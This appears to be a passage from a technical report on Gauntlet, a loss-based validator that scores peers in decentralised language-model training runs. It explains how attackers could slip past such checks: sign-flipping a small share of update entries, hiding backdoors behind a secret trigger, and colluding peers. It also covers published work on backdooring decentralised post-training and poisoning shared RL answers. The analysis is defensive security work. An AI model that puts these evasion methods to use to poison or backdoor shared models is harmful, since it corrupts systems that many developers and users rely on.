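Both runs relied mainly on Gauntlet, the scheme introduced in the 2025 paper. A validator, which is a participant that scores the others, applies a peer's message to the shared model and measures whether the model gets better. For a small batch of data, the score is

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ),

where L is the loss on the batch, θ the shared model, Δ the peer's message and β a step size smaller than the learning rate. A positive score means that the message lowered the loss. For a small step, the score is approximately β⟨g, Δ⟩, where g is the gradient on that batch.

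As in FLTrust, the comparison does not depend on any other client's mask. In the earlier example with four parameters, client B sent (0, −0.6, 0, −0.6), and reversing its signs left its distance from client A's message unchanged. The loss check does separate the honest message from the reversed one. If these vectors are pseudo-gradients, the validator's gradient is (0.55, −0.55, 0.55, −0.55) and β is 0.1, the honest message scores about +0.066 and the reversed one about −0.066.

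Individual scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks the peers it has just checked and feeds their ranks into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The validator also tests whether peers copy others' work. It assigns each peer its own data and compares the peer's score on that data with its score on other data. A peer that trained on its assigned data should usually score better there. The peer's final score is its OpenSkill rating multiplied by a running average of its results on the copying test.

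The validator also runs checks that need little compute, on timing, format and whether the peer's model matches its own. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures reduce it to 24% of its previous value. In each round of the smaller run, the 15 highest-scoring peers contributed.

The payment rule discourages people from registering many weak peers because rewards grow with the square of the score. If scores were proportional to computing power, someone who split their hardware among ten accounts would earn about a tenth as much. A saboteur who does not care about the tokens could ignore this loss.

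Checking by loss takes much more memory and computation than measuring distances. The validator needs the whole model, which takes about 144 GB at 16 bits per parameter in the larger run. For each peer it checks, it also needs the loss on two batches before and after the update. Lidin and colleagues could check five peers per round in the smaller run, which requires up to 20 loss measurements. If the validator also checked five per round in the larger run, where 24.4 peers were active on average, it would skip a given peer in about 80% of rounds. The chance of skipping that peer ten rounds in a row would be about 10%.

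The method also needs data that represents what the model should learn. Language-model training has such data because its text is public and peers draw from the same collection. In federated learning, the server usually has no such data, and if it used a small public sample, honest clients with unusual data might score badly, as in FLTrust.

### What the loss check can miss

An attacker can hide harmful entries in a message that is useful overall. Suppose an honest message scores 1 and each entry's share of that score equals its share of the squared length. If the attacker reverses the signs of entries that hold 10% of the squared length, the score falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is still clearly positive. The attacker could make up for the loss by training on more data. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a peer that processed twice the standard number of tokens (pieces of text) received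 a much higher rating.

Backdoors are even harder to detect. If the attacker uses the same 10% for parameters that barely affect ordinary text, the score falls only to about 0.9. The validator would notice the backdoor only if its batch contained the trigger, which might be a phrase only the attacker knows. The test for copied work would not help, because the attacker can train honestly on its assigned data and then add the backdoor. The validator also checks each message separately, so it does not measure the combined effect of colluding peers.

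An attacker may need to control only a small part of a model to backdoor it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), each participant holds one part of a language model during fine-tuning. The attacker controls a single middle part and sees neither the input text nor the output. The attacker first trains a backdoored copy of the model offline, then uses it to insert the backdoor step by step during the shared training. The participants do not send sparse updates, so this is not a test of Gauntlet.

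Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single bad message can enter the average before the sender's score falls. They report that scaling messages to equal length greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious peers in practice, but give no measurements. Their simulations cover the peer with more data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, neither of which tries to poison the model.

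The report on the larger run describes the checks but no deliberate attack on them. On average, about seven of the 24 active peers did not contribute to a given round. That number is a poor measure of attacks, because the system excludes peers for failed checks, weak results or suspected copying, and caps contributors at 20. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on standard benchmarks. These scores show that the run was not badly sabotaged, but they would not reveal a backdoor.

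Some open systems don't send updates, so they avoid the problem of masks, but they can still be poisoned. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which participants share the answers their models generate, and attackers can poison training by sharing malicious ones. Two defences, one based on the probabilities of the words and one on a second language model that judges the answers, stopped up to 100% of attacks. However, without a length limit, they could not distinguish honest answers from the very long ones that one attack used to slow training.

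Gauntlet also makes the validator a target. In the smaller run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the list of contributing peers, so whoever controlled it could admit malicious messages directly. *PoGO* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of training progress as an alternative to scores that dishonest participants might collude to manipulate. However, a proof that a peer trained correctly would not show that its data were free of a backdoor.

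Covenant AI, the company behind the larger run, has since left Bittensor and accused one of the network's co-founders of having far more control than its public image suggests. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported the accusations and noted that nobody had independently confirmed them. They concern governance and money, not poisoned updates, but every defence described so far assumes that whoever selects and combines the updates is honest.
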